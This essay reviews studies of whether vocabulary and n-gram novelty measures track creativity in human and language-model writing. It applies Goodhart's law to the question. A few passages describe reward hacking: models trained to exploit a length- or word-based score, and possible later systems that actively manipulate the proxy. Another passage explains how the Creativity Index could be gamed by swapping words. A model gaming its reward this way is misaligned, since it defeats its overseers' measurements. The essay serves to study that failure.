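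However, that index rises with length. Under Heaps' law with β at 0.7, doubling the length of a text raises it by about 15%. Four indices that correct better for length, including two versions of MTLD, correlated with the number of uses at only 0.02 to 0.08, while the plain number of content words correlated at 0.43. Students who thought of more uses for a paperclip had mostly just written more. The researchers also counted the uses without rating their originality, so the study is weak evidence about creativity in either direction.

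### The common causes

Reading is probably one reason that vocabulary and originality go together in people. Someone who reads widely learns uncommon words and also encounters enough plots to know which ones are overused. Education has similar effects. A writer who makes the effort to revise a story will cut repeated words and may also abandon the first idea that came to mind. Reading, education and effort therefore raise both vocabulary and originality, even if neither of those affects the other.

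The evidence for these causes is indirect. Flynn and Allen cite earlier research in which the lexical properties of students' essays accounted for 44% of the variance in the students' vocabulary knowledge, so the words in a text reflect what its writer knows. Zedelius and colleagues gave their students puzzles in which they had to find a word that links three others, such as "black" for "board", "magic" and "death". Scores on these puzzles, which earlier researchers have linked to verbal ability, correlated with Voice at 0.22 and 0.32. Zedelius and colleagues mention intelligence, motivation, openness and an interest in the arts as possible reasons their creativity measures correlate.

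Effort or typing speed could explain much of Flynn and Allen's result. Students who wrote more content words also named more animals in a minute (a correlation of 0.30), a task that takes little originality. A student who types quickly or takes the study seriously will write more on every task.

Suppose that reading has a correlation of 0.55 with both vocabulary and originality, and that nothing else connects vocabulary to originality. Their correlation will then be 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. But among writers who have all read the same amount, it will be zero. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any measure connected to its target only through a shared cause is useless for telling cases apart when that cause doesn't vary.

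The drafts of a single language model are close to that situation. Training exposes the model to more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the resulting vocabulary is available for every draft, whether its idea is good or bad. Differences in reading can't explain why one draft is more original than another, because the same model wrote both. So a correlation between vocabulary and creativity across people gives little reason to expect one across a model's drafts. Something else might still produce one, such as a detailed prompt that elicits both rarer words and a less obvious plot. Researchers therefore have to measure the correlation again for models, on the kind of text they want to judge.

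### Four ways for the link to fail

All four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law apply to word measures.

| Variant | How the link between score and creativity fails | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects error | Choosing texts by their scores |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at very high scores | Choosing texts by their scores, and reaching unusual ones |
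| Causal | Changing a text raises its score but not the cause that linked the score to creativity | Someone who changes the texts |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the score | A writer, developer or model that responds to the score |

Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures, but causal and adversarial failures require someone or something that alters the texts to raise their scores.

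### Choosing the highest score

Suppose that an evaluator generates 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest vocabulary score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the score and creativity have a correlation of r, the chosen draft's expected creativity is only r times as far above the mean:

expected gain in creativity ≈ 2.5 × r standard deviations

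If r is 0.3, the gain is 0.75 standard deviations. If r is 0.07, close to what Flynn and Allen found for the length-corrected indices, the gain is 0.18. If readers' ratings average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen draft would get about 5.75 on average in the first case and 5.18 in the second, while the most creative draft in the batch would get about 7.5. The chosen draft has about a 22% chance of being less creative than average at the higher correlation and a 43% chance at the lower one, compared with 50% for a draft picked at random.

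Generating more drafts raises the top score faster than it raises creativity. All the figures below are in standard deviations.

| Number of drafts | Top score | Gain in creativity, r = 0.3 | Gain in creativity, r = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 0.27 |

A reader with perfect judgement who kept the best of three random drafts would gain 0.85 standard deviations, slightly more than they would gain by using a word score with a correlation of 0.3 to choose from a hundred. But real readers have imperfect judgement, and counting words takes almost no effort, so a weak measure can still be worth using to shorten a list before someone reads it.

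*Why the tails come apart* explains this effect with scatter plots. A baseball's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand correlates strongly with its speed as it crosses the plate, but the fastest pitches by one measure aren't the fastest by the other. The points on such a plot form a rough ellipse, and because its ends are rounded, the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest. A weaker correlation makes the ellipse rounder and the mismatch larger.

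*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of the classification, argues that the regressional variant isn't really Goodhart's law. The argument has some merit, because selecting drafts by score doesn't change how much extra creativity each extra point predicts. But the correlation does shrink among the selected texts, since their scores are so similar. If it is 0.30 among all drafts, it will be about 0.13 among the top-scoring tenth. An evaluator who finds a weaker correlation among high-scoring texts therefore can't conclude that anyone has gamed the measure.

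This arithmetic assumes that the drafts are independent, that their scores follow a bell curve, and that creativity rises linearly with the score. It also assumes that r was measured on the same kind of drafts the evaluator is choosing among. An r of 0.3 from a study of students does not meet that condition if the drafts are a model's.

The bell curve matters most when selection is severe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure hard depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, or how common very large discrepancies are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and long tails make the harmful outcome more likely.

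For example, suppose one draft in every 1,000 is a jumble of words, and a jumble gets a higher Creativity Index than any sensible draft. The top scorer among 10 drafts has a 1% chance of being a jumble. Among 100 drafts the chance is about 10%, and among 10,000 it is almost certain. An evaluator who tested the method on small batches would see it work, then get nonsense after scaling it up. The error in this example also isn't independent of creativity, because the jumbling that raises the score makes the draft meaningless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without assuming independence, so it suits word measures better.

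### Beyond the usual range

The relationship between vocabulary and creativity may also be curved. Let x be a vocabulary score from 0 to 1, and suppose that creativity, T, follows a simple invented formula:

T = 4x(1 − x)

At x = 0 the text repeats one word, and its creativity is zero. Creativity rises to 0.75 at x = 0.25 and peaks at 1 at x = 0.5. After that the words become too obscure and disconnected for readers to follow, so creativity falls to 0.75 at x = 0.75 and to zero at x = 1.

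Suppose a researcher studies ordinary texts, with values of x spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The correlation between x and T is 0.97. The best-fitting straight line is roughly T = 0.17 + 2x, which predicts a creativity of 2.17 at x = 1. That is more than twice the highest possible value, and the true value there is zero. A developer who trusted the line and maximised x would therefore produce text with the lowest possible creativity.

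The formula contains no random error, so this failure is different from the regressional one. Within the researcher's sample, a higher score always means a more creative text. A careful plot would show the curve flattening as x approaches 0.5, but this would be easy to miss in noisy real ratings. Nobody has shown that creativity follows this curve, but the example illustrates that even a near-perfect correlation is no evidence about texts outside the sampled range.

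The downward half of the curve matters only if a method can push x that far. Suppose a model's drafts have an average x of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The top scorer among 100 drafts will have an x of about 0.45 and a creativity of about 0.99, so selection works extremely well. Selection would do harm only if it picked a draft above 0.75, where creativity is lower than in an average draft. If x follows a bell curve, only about one draft in five billion is that extreme. Training has no such limit, because it changes which drafts are typical. Extremal failure can happen without an optimiser, but an optimiser makes it much more likely.

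A straight line that fits only part of a curve is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Extremal failure can also come from a change in regime, where a different process produces the extreme values. Among people, prose with a fairly rare and varied vocabulary often comes from well-read writers, but a page on which nearly every word is rare and none repeats is more likely to come from a glossary or a list of chemicals. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

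### Adding words without their cause

Choosing writers with large vocabularies can find more original ones because it tends to pick people who have read a lot. In the earlier example, where reading was the only link between vocabulary and originality, the top scorer among 100 writers is 2.5 standard deviations above average in vocabulary and 0.75 above average in originality. Swapping rare words into an average writer's story could raise its vocabulary score by the same 2.5 standard deviations, but it would add no originality because the writer has read no more than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes students' test scores.

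*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language-model training in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges, may then learn to favour length, and optimising for its scores will produce longer answers that are no better. This is convincing if the language model learns to pad its answers, because the failure depends on adding length without adding information. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers should still favour informative ones.

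Added vocabulary can even lower readers' opinion of a writer. In three experiments, Oppenheimer (2005), *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, varied the complexity of texts and asked readers to judge the author's intelligence. Readers gave lower ratings when the texts were more complex. This result may not carry over to judgements of a text's creativity, but it shows that readers can react badly to elaborate language even if intelligent people tend to know more words.

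Vocabulary probably also has some direct effect on creativity. "The buttermilky fog" is more vivid than "the thick fog", and a writer with a smaller vocabulary might not have thought of it. If effects like this explain part of the correlation, adding well-chosen words would produce part of the expected gain. The studies of essays, stories and novels can't show how large that part is, because the researchers observed vocabulary without changing it. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* proposes the right kind of experiment, which is to alter promising linguistic features in fragments of novels and test whether readers' ratings change.

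### Writing for the score

A measure can become less reliable when the people it judges know about it. According to Oppenheimer, most undergraduates admit to using more complex vocabulary to seem intelligent. If graders reward long words, students with weak ideas have the most to gain from adding them. The correlation between vocabulary and the quality of ideas will then fall, even if the graders never change a text themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by such incentives cobra effects, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

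Someone who knows a metric's exact formula can do far more to raise the score than consult a thesaurus. The shortest sequences the Creativity Index normally checks are five words long. A cheat could copy a page from a famous novel and replace every fifth word with an unexpected one. Every five-word sequence would then include a replacement, so a search for exact matches would find almost nothing. The page would score close to the maximum even though 80% of its words came from the novel. Searching for close paraphrases as well would make this harder, but the cheat could then study the new formula. The type–token ratio is even easier to exploit, since a writer can raise it by writing less.

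Developers have a similar incentive if a public ranking rewards lexical richness. Training reinforces any habit that raises the score, so a model can exploit the measure without intending to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* limits the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law to models that actively manipulate the proxy. In 2022 its researchers thought their own models were too weak to do this, but found it entirely plausible that later systems would be able to.

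Keeping the formula secret makes it harder for human writers to tailor a text to the measure, but it gives no protection when the score is the training reward.

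## Word measures compared with readers' judgements

Vocabulary is linked to creativity in people for reasons that mostly don't apply to a language model's drafts, so only readers' judgements of model-written text can show whether word measures work on it. Two studies have collected such judgements of both human and model writing. In one, professional writers were more likely to call a phrase creative if its n-gram novelty was high, although they called few phrases creative overall. In the other, readers' ratings of whole stories had almost no relationship with n-gram novelty or lexical diversity.

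### Professional writers and single phrases

Saakyan and colleagues took 50 passages from stories in the *New Yorker* and summarized each in one sentence. They then had an open model write a passage of similar length from each summary, in the style of the original author. OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 25, and the newer OLMo-2, with 32 billion, wrote the other 25. The training data of both models is public, so the researchers could calculate n-gram novelty against it.

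A program split the passages into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them. Three of the 26 writers separately judged each highlighted expression for sense, fit and novelty. They had to explain in writing why they found an expression novel, and could also mark creative expressions that the program had not highlighted. The writers gave 7,542 ratings in the main study, or 8,618 including a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

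The program highlighted only expressions with a large enough share of word sequences missing from a reference collection, although the threshold was low. The most commonplace phrases therefore received no individual ratings.

The odds that a writer judged an expression creative rose by a factor of about 1.95 for each standard deviation increase in n-gram perplexity. The statistical model allows for differences between writers, passages and sources. Its published coefficients give the following chances that a typical writer would judge an expression creative.

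| N-gram novelty of the expression | Human text | OLMo-2 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Average | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 12.5% | 7.2% |

A human-written expression that scores two standard deviations above average on the word measure is more than three times as likely to seem creative to a writer judging it as an average one, but seven times out of eight the writer still won't call it creative.

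### What the 91% figure means

The study's best-known result is that about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative. This is less damning than it sounds, because the writers marked only about 7% of the highlighted expressions as novel. An expression picked at random from those highlighted would have about a 93% chance of not being marked as novel.

Even with a perfect measure, most ratings in the top quarter would not be favourable. If 7% of all ratings are favourable and all of them fall in the top quarter, they make up 28% of that quarter, and the other 72% are not favourable. Chance would give 93%, so the observed 91% is about a tenth of the way from chance to perfection.

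The measure looks better with a different base rate. For their main analysis, Saakyan and colleagues added the expressions that the program had not highlighted, and counted them as not creative unless a writer had marked them. By a rough count, 4.5% of the nearly 16,000 ratings in this larger set are favourable. Chance would then give a failure rate of 95.5%, and a perfect measure would give 82%. The observed rate of 91% is a third of the way from chance to perfect. With either base rate, n-gram novelty captures some information about creativity but misses most of it.

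The 91% also seems to count ratings rather than expressions. The article describes it as the share of expressions that no annotator judged creative, but this doesn't fit its other figures. Of the 2,514 highlighted expressions, 427 (17%) were novel according to at least one writer. The top quarter should exceed that average, yet the article's description would put it at only 9%. Overall, the share of expressions that at least one writer found novel is about 2.4 times the share of favourable ratings. If the same ratio holds in the top quarter, at least one of the three writers found about 22% of those expressions creative.

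The writers often disagreed about which expressions were novel. In the main study, their "novel" marks, about 530 in all, fell on 427 different expressions. That is much closer to the number expected if they had marked expressions at random (about 490) than if all three had always agreed (about 176).

Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement coefficient of 0.78 for novelty, but this overstates the writers' agreement because it treats "novel" and "not novel" as equally likely by chance. Two writers who each marked a random 7% of expressions as novel would agree 87% of the time, nearly always on "not novel", and would get a coefficient of 0.74. When experts agree this little, no measure can predict an individual writer's judgement well.

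### Plain phrases and strained ones

About 24% of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram perplexity, and 7% were in the lowest quarter. "Knowing that he wouldn't" was two standard deviations below average, but a writer praised its blunt honesty as surprising. "You're the ugliest woman I've ever seen" interrupts an innocuous description of a date. Both phrases are effective because of where they appear in the story, which n-gram perplexity doesn't take into account.

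Other phrases apply familiar wording to a new object. One story describes a felled pine bough lying across a roof "like the severed hand of a giant". Plenty of fantasy fiction probably mentions severed hands and giants together, but not to describe branches.

"The days of the week whisk by like panties" scored 1.4 standard deviations below average, which is puzzling because it's hard to believe that many people have written anything similar. The line might be quoted somewhere in the reference collection, which would make its words look predictable. Saakyan and colleagues found that their checks for copies in OLMo's training data had missed two of their passages, and they removed both from the analysis.

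Word measures can also make the opposite error, giving a high score to a phrase that is new but doesn't work. OLMo-2's phrase "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" scored two standard deviations above average for novelty, but a writer objected to its mixed metaphor. Another excerpt had a Creativity Index of 68.5% even though it included the nonsensical phrase "feet carved solitary sonnets".

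To study this error, the researchers tested whether, among expressions that made sense on their own, the more novel ones fit their passages less well. N-gram novelty made no difference in human text, but in OLMo-2's text each additional standard deviation of novelty raised the odds of a poor fit by about 62%. The table gives the chance that a typical writer would say an expression didn't fit, again calculated from the published coefficients.

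| Source | Average novelty | 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| OLMo | 8% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 | 1.3% | 3.2% |

OLMo-2's ordinary phrases fit their context at least as well as those of *New Yorker* authors, but its most unusual phrases fit less well. The fit of OLMo's phrases also declined with novelty, but this trend was not significantly different from that of human text, which was flat. These declines are small in absolute terms, since even OLMo-2's most novel phrases usually fit.

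Saakyan and colleagues conclude that open models produce less fitting expressions as they "try to generate more n-gram novel text". Their experiment compared novel and ordinary phrases within the same output. It didn't test this conclusion, because they never asked the models for more novel text. The result is a reason for caution when picking out a model's most novel phrases, but only indirect evidence about the effect of pushing a model to write more of them.

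### GPT-5 and Claude 4.1

OLMo and OLMo-2 were not among the strongest models of their time, so the researchers ran a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Each model wrote five passages from the same kind of prompt, and four writers from the original group rated them. The odds that a rater judged an expression creative were about half as high for either model's text as for human text. For a typical rater, the chance was about 2.3% for each model's text and 4.4% for the *New Yorker* text.

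The two newer models did no better than OLMo-2, but the comparison is imprecise because it used five passages from each. For GPT-5, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to 0.94, so the true gap could be anywhere from very large to almost nothing. Both models date from August 2025 and have since been superseded. The human passages set a high standard because the *New Yorker* publishes some of the most carefully selected fiction in English.

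As with OLMo-2, the more novel a phrase was, the less well it tended to fit its context, but the trend was not statistically significant for either GPT-5 or Claude. Writers had found a poor fit only 43 times in GPT-5's text and 12 times in Claude's, too few to reveal any but a very strong trend. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their training data private, so the researchers could only estimate how novel the phrases were for these models.

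### The Creativity Index against an LLM judge

Saakyan and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index on whole passages, using an existing set of expert preferences. Each of the 150 pairs contained two imitations of a famous author, one by a formally trained writer and one by a language model. Three experts judged each pair, giving 450 preferences. The researchers compared the index with an LLM judge, GPT-5. They gave it examples of the professional writers' ratings, had it list the novel expressions in each passage, and scored the passage by the number of those expressions per word.

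The Creativity Index and the judge's score both predicted which passages experts preferred. A lead of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of preference by 1.66 for the index and 1.88 for the judge. This is good evidence for the index because expert readers compared whole passages, although preferring one of two imitations is not quite the same as judging creativity.

The judge's advantage is slight. When the researchers put both scores into one statistical model, neither clearly improved on the other. The article gives a p-value of 0.010 for the judge, but this appears to be a misprint, because the confidence interval for the judge's coefficient runs from −0.09 to 1.05, which implies a p-value of about 0.10.

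GPT-5 also had to find the expressions that the professional writers had marked in their own study. Its F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the right expressions and few wrong ones, was about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions and 14 for poorly fitting ones. Random guessing scored about 10 and 2. GPT-5 was much better at recognising novelty than at recognising when an expression lacked appropriateness, the part of creativity that n-gram novelty does not measure.

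The judge's count of poorly fitting expressions predicted ordinary users' preferences in 450 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A passage with a count one standard deviation higher than the other passage's had 23% lower odds of being chosen. The count did not predict the experts' preferences.

### Readers' ratings of whole stories

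Tutone and colleagues randomly selected 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3) each wrote 20 more stories based on different prompts from the collection. Readers saw one story at a time, without knowing who or what had written it. They rated it from 1 to 5 for overall creativity and for ten related qualities, including novelty, surprise, value and elaboration (richness of detail).

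The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity and no higher than 0.11 with any other quality. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the stories by score with their order by rating. Perplexity, calculated with Llama 3, had weak negative correlations with almost every quality, the strongest being −0.23 with effectiveness (how well the story entertains and satisfies its prompt). The highest positive correlation between an automatic measure and any of the readers' ratings was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration.

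Lexical diversity matched readers' judgements no better than n-gram novelty did. Stories with a higher expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) tended to get slightly lower ratings for surprise, originality and value, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. Among the human stories alone, EAD correlated most negatively with elaboration and creativity. Tutone and colleagues suggest that very varied wording may make a story less cohesive. But EAD falls as a story gets longer, and longer stories have more room for detail, so length could produce the same pattern.

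The sample limits what these figures can show. With 200 stories, a correlation of 0.07 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The study collected 441 ratings from 115 people, or about 2.2 per story, so one reader's taste could easily decide whether a story ranked high or low. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) averaged four readers' ratings for each story and required each reader to spend at least 45 seconds on it.

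Noisy ratings make correlations look weaker than they are. If two readers' creativity ratings of the same story have a correlation of 0.25, then with an average of 2.2 ratings per story, measured correlations would be about a third lower than the true ones. The Creativity Index's measured correlation of 0.07 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.11, and the top of its margin of error, 0.21, to about 0.32. A modest relationship is therefore still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

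A more serious problem is that readers could read every story in either English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Models had translated all the stories, including the human ones. A translation can preserve a plot, but it changes the word sequences that determine a story's Creativity Index. Anyone who read the Italian version was therefore judging different words from those an English-language measure scores. The database recorded which language each reader used, so the correlations could be recalculated using only ratings from people who read in English, although that might leave few ratings.

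### The LLM judge's ratings of the same stories

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, rate the stories for the same 11 qualities. They asked for each rating in a separate conversation, so that a high score for one quality wouldn't influence the next. The table shows average ratings for five of the qualities.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: model stories |
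|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two groups of stories about equally creative. They rated the models' stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity (how genuine and personal the writing seems). Llama rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

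Llama gave every model-written story full marks for creativity, so its scores could not be used to rank them. Its ratings of human stories varied more, and their correlation with readers' ratings was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. These are Kendall rank correlations, which are usually lower than the Spearman correlations used for the word measures. Llama was a weak guide to the creativity of human stories, but probably a better one than the Creativity Index.

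The article's discussion overstates the disagreement when it says that Llama's scores "completely failed to correlate with human judgments". For human-written stories, the correlations were statistically significant for seven of the 11 qualities. The article also calls Llama's favourable scoring of model-written stories a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of them. The result is evidence of a preference for AI writing in general, and it comes from a single judge. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might be biased to a different degree.

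Llama's creativity ratings also seemed to reflect something different from readers' ratings. Readers' ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama's were most closely related to elaboration and had no correlation with its own ratings for surprise. Llama also tended to rate stories as less original when their words were harder for it to predict. A language model's perplexity scores and originality ratings are therefore not interchangeable.

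### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference between the writers' and the readers' results probably comes from the length of text being judged. Novelty varies a lot from one expression to the next, but much of that variation averages out over a whole story. A 400-word passage in the study by Saakyan and colleagues contained roughly 50 expressions. A typical writer had a 3.6% chance of finding any one of them creative, which gives about 1.8 creative expressions per passage. In an unusually novel passage, with average novelty 0.2 standard deviations higher, the same writer would find about 2.0. Few readers would notice that difference, particularly when they are also judging the plot, the characters and the ending.

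The two groups of readers also had different tasks. The professional writers were paid to examine wording, and the program had already highlighted unusual word sequences. Their instructions defined a novel expression as one that was unusual, surprising or original in context, which is close to what n-gram perplexity measures. Tutone and colleagues recruited academics, students and other volunteers, who gave overall impressions of stories they may have read in translation.

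The choice of measure could also matter, since one study used n-gram perplexity and the other the Creativity Index. Tutone and colleagues also counted sequences of 5 to 12 words. Li-Chun Lu and colleagues found that a similarly wide range shrank the percentage gap between human and model texts. But the range is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.07, because adding long sequences barely changes the stories' ranking.

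The Creativity Index also matched expert readers' judgements reasonably well in the test on imitations of famous authors, so its failure with the Reddit stories can't be due to the measure alone. The readers, the translations, the kind of writing and the form of the question could all have contributed. Choosing the better of two passages is easier than rating one story on a five-point scale. A more direct test would ask the same readers to judge both the phrases and the complete stories in one language.

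The evidence from phrases is more useful for editing a draft line by line, while the evidence from stories is more useful for comparing models. Ranking models by the average Creativity Index of their stories would need support from story-level ratings, which so far provide very little.

### Lines that people quote

Readers also express a judgement when they choose which lines of a book or film to quote. Yazan, Akdağ and Dell’Anna (2026), in *What Makes Literary Quotes Stand Out?*, took 4,569 quotes from Goodreads, a website where readers share and "like" passages from books, and compared them with passages of similar length from the same books. They did the same for 4,569 quotes from older, out-of-copyright books. Comparing passages from the same book removes most of the influence of an author's general style.

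The quoted passages had slightly lower lexical diversity, measured with MTLD, than the unquoted ones. Cliff's delta was −0.19 for the Goodreads sample and −0.13 for the older books. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random quote scores higher than a random unquoted passage, minus the chance that it scores lower. Without ties, −0.19 means that the quote scores higher about 40% of the time. By the thresholds that Yazan and colleagues use, the first difference is small and the second negligible.

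MTLD is unreliable for texts as short as these quotes. *Quote Detection* (Tekir, Güzel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the collection that the older quotes come from. The average quote in that collection has 47 words, less than half the 100-word minimum that other researchers set. With thousands of quotes, random errors should largely cancel out, but a small average difference could still result from applying the formula to short passages.

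Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that readers' endorsement reflects value, which is only one part of creativity. People may share a familiar thought because it is comforting or because they admire its author. The study is therefore evidence that the passages readers value most don't have a more varied vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether they are more original.

The article also concludes that widely shared quotes use accessible vocabulary. Their vocabulary is more accessible than that of non-fiction such as Wikipedia, and the most popular quotes are simpler than other quotes. But the quotes were slightly harder to read than passages from the same books according to the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which penalises long words and sentences, so readers weren't simply picking the easiest passages.

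Film quotes give a different result for lexical rarity. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) used the scripts of about 1,000 films and a list of memorable lines chosen by IMDb users. They paired each memorable line with another that the same character says at nearly the same point in the film, with the same number of words, which produced about 2,200 pairs. The memorable line had the less common words in 61% of pairs, judged by word frequency in a collection of news articles. It had the less common two-word sequences in 59% of pairs and the less common three-word sequences in 60%.

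The memorable lines were at least as grammatically conventional as the others. The researchers describe them as unusual word choices on a common grammatical framework. This is consistent with readers wanting both novelty and appropriateness, because ordinary grammar keeps an unusual word easy to understand.

But word rarity was a weak guide to memorability. In a pilot study, six people who hadn't seen the films picked the memorable line 78% of the time, and about 11,300 visitors to an online version averaged 72%. A program that combined the commonness of words and grammar with other features reached only 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The line in the article's title, "You had me at hello", is an exception because it uses only everyday words.

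The findings for books and films are compatible because one concerns lexical rarity and the other lexical diversity. A line can repeat an uncommon word for effect, which raises its rarity but lowers its diversity. The two effects are also about equally weak. If there are no ties, rarer words in 61% of pairs correspond to a Cliff's delta of 0.22, compared with −0.19 for lexical diversity.

Two studies conflict more directly on how predictable quotes are to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Tekir and colleagues found that quotes were less predictable than the surrounding text, but Yazan and colleagues found that quotes from the same collection were slightly more predictable than other passages. Length probably explains the conflict. GPT-2 predicts each word from the ones before it, so it had far more context in the surrounding text, which averaged about 590 words, than in a 47-word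 quote. The later study compared passages of similar length, so its result is more trustworthy.

Even so, fame may have made the quotes more predictable. A popular quote may appear many times in the web pages used to train a language model, which makes its words easy for the model to predict, however surprising they were to the first readers. A line's n-gram novelty score also falls as people copy it. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring commonness against a collection of text too old to contain most modern film quotes.

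## Varied words and original ideas

A writer can express a stock idea in varied words or an original idea in plain ones. In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and in 16 a bakery is mentioned as a landmark.

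The wording of these continuations varies much more than the plot. One policeman says "Take the second left and cross the square", and another says "take your second left, pass the old library". Both give the same direction, but the lines share only one pair of consecutive words, "second left", and no run of three. Together they score 0.93 on distinct-2 and a perfect 1 on distinct-3. Kafka's policeman says "Give it up! Give it up", which uses only common words and has three types in six tokens. Its type–token ratio is 0.50, compared with 0.88 for the first GPT-4 line quoted here.

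### Three levels of variety

Researchers can measure variety within one text, among one model's texts, or among the texts of different models or writers. The type–token ratio and MTLD usually measure variety within a single text. A high score on either is not evidence of variety at the other two levels, because a model can repeat one varied story, as in the earlier example.

Guo and colleagues distinguish per-input diversity, the variety among a model's answers to one prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among its answers to different prompts. A model that tells the same story whenever users ask for one about a lost dog could still have high across-input diversity, because prompts about pirates and weddings would produce stories on other subjects.

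Readers can miss repetition between texts too, especially if they see one story at a time, as in the study by Tutone and colleagues. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's story may seem novel to someone who has read few of its stories and banal to someone who has read many. This could partly explain why studies disagree about how creative models are.

Models can even repeat the same rare words from story to story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3%.

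Most of these words are uncommon elsewhere. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and "Elara" hardly occurred in the novels. A measure of lexical rarity based on published fiction would therefore score a story higher for using the names that make it resemble the others. N-gram novelty has the same weakness if the reference collection contains little AI writing. One Gemini story describes Elias, a lighthouse keeper, as "a man composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears". The phrase is probably new, but the character is a familiar one in the models' stories.

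The prompts gave the models almost no direction, so the repetition may be worse here than in ordinary use. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they studied only the simple ones in detail. They also found that fewer than 4% of the stories in the data used to train OLMo 3 after its initial training contained any of the 11 words, so the model wasn't simply copying the most common kind of story in that data.

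### Plots, solutions and research papers

Li-Chun Lu and colleagues tested whether word measures track original ideas by comparing supposedly creative and uncreative texts. The texts were the film plots described earlier, solutions to practical problems, and the introductions of research papers.

| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common sentence pattern | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
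| Human film plots | 0.72 | 7.03 | 77.3% | 2.69 |
| Model film plots | 0.53 | 7.36 | 96.7% | 2.02 |
| Unconventional solutions | 0.76 | 13.98 | 38.7% | 3.02 |
| Conventional solutions | 0.75 | 14.11 | 31.9% | 2.60 |
| Accepted papers | 0.71 | 8.62 | 54.6% | 2.84 |
| Rejected papers | 0.71 | 8.50 | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The sentence patterns are sequences of parts of speech that recur across many texts, such as a determiner followed by a noun and a verb. A lower share of these patterns is supposed to indicate more creative writing.

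The Creativity Index separated the film plots well. If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 94% of the plots correctly. The same method would classify about 52% of the solutions correctly, barely better than chance, and would be useless for the papers. Perplexity didn't separate any of the three pairs.

Li-Chun Lu and colleagues conclude that the index mainly reflects "lexical diversity" and misses the originality of ideas. But the index measures n-gram novelty, and they didn't calculate lexical diversity for these texts. Their broader point about wording and ideas is plausible, though some of the three comparisons support it better than others.

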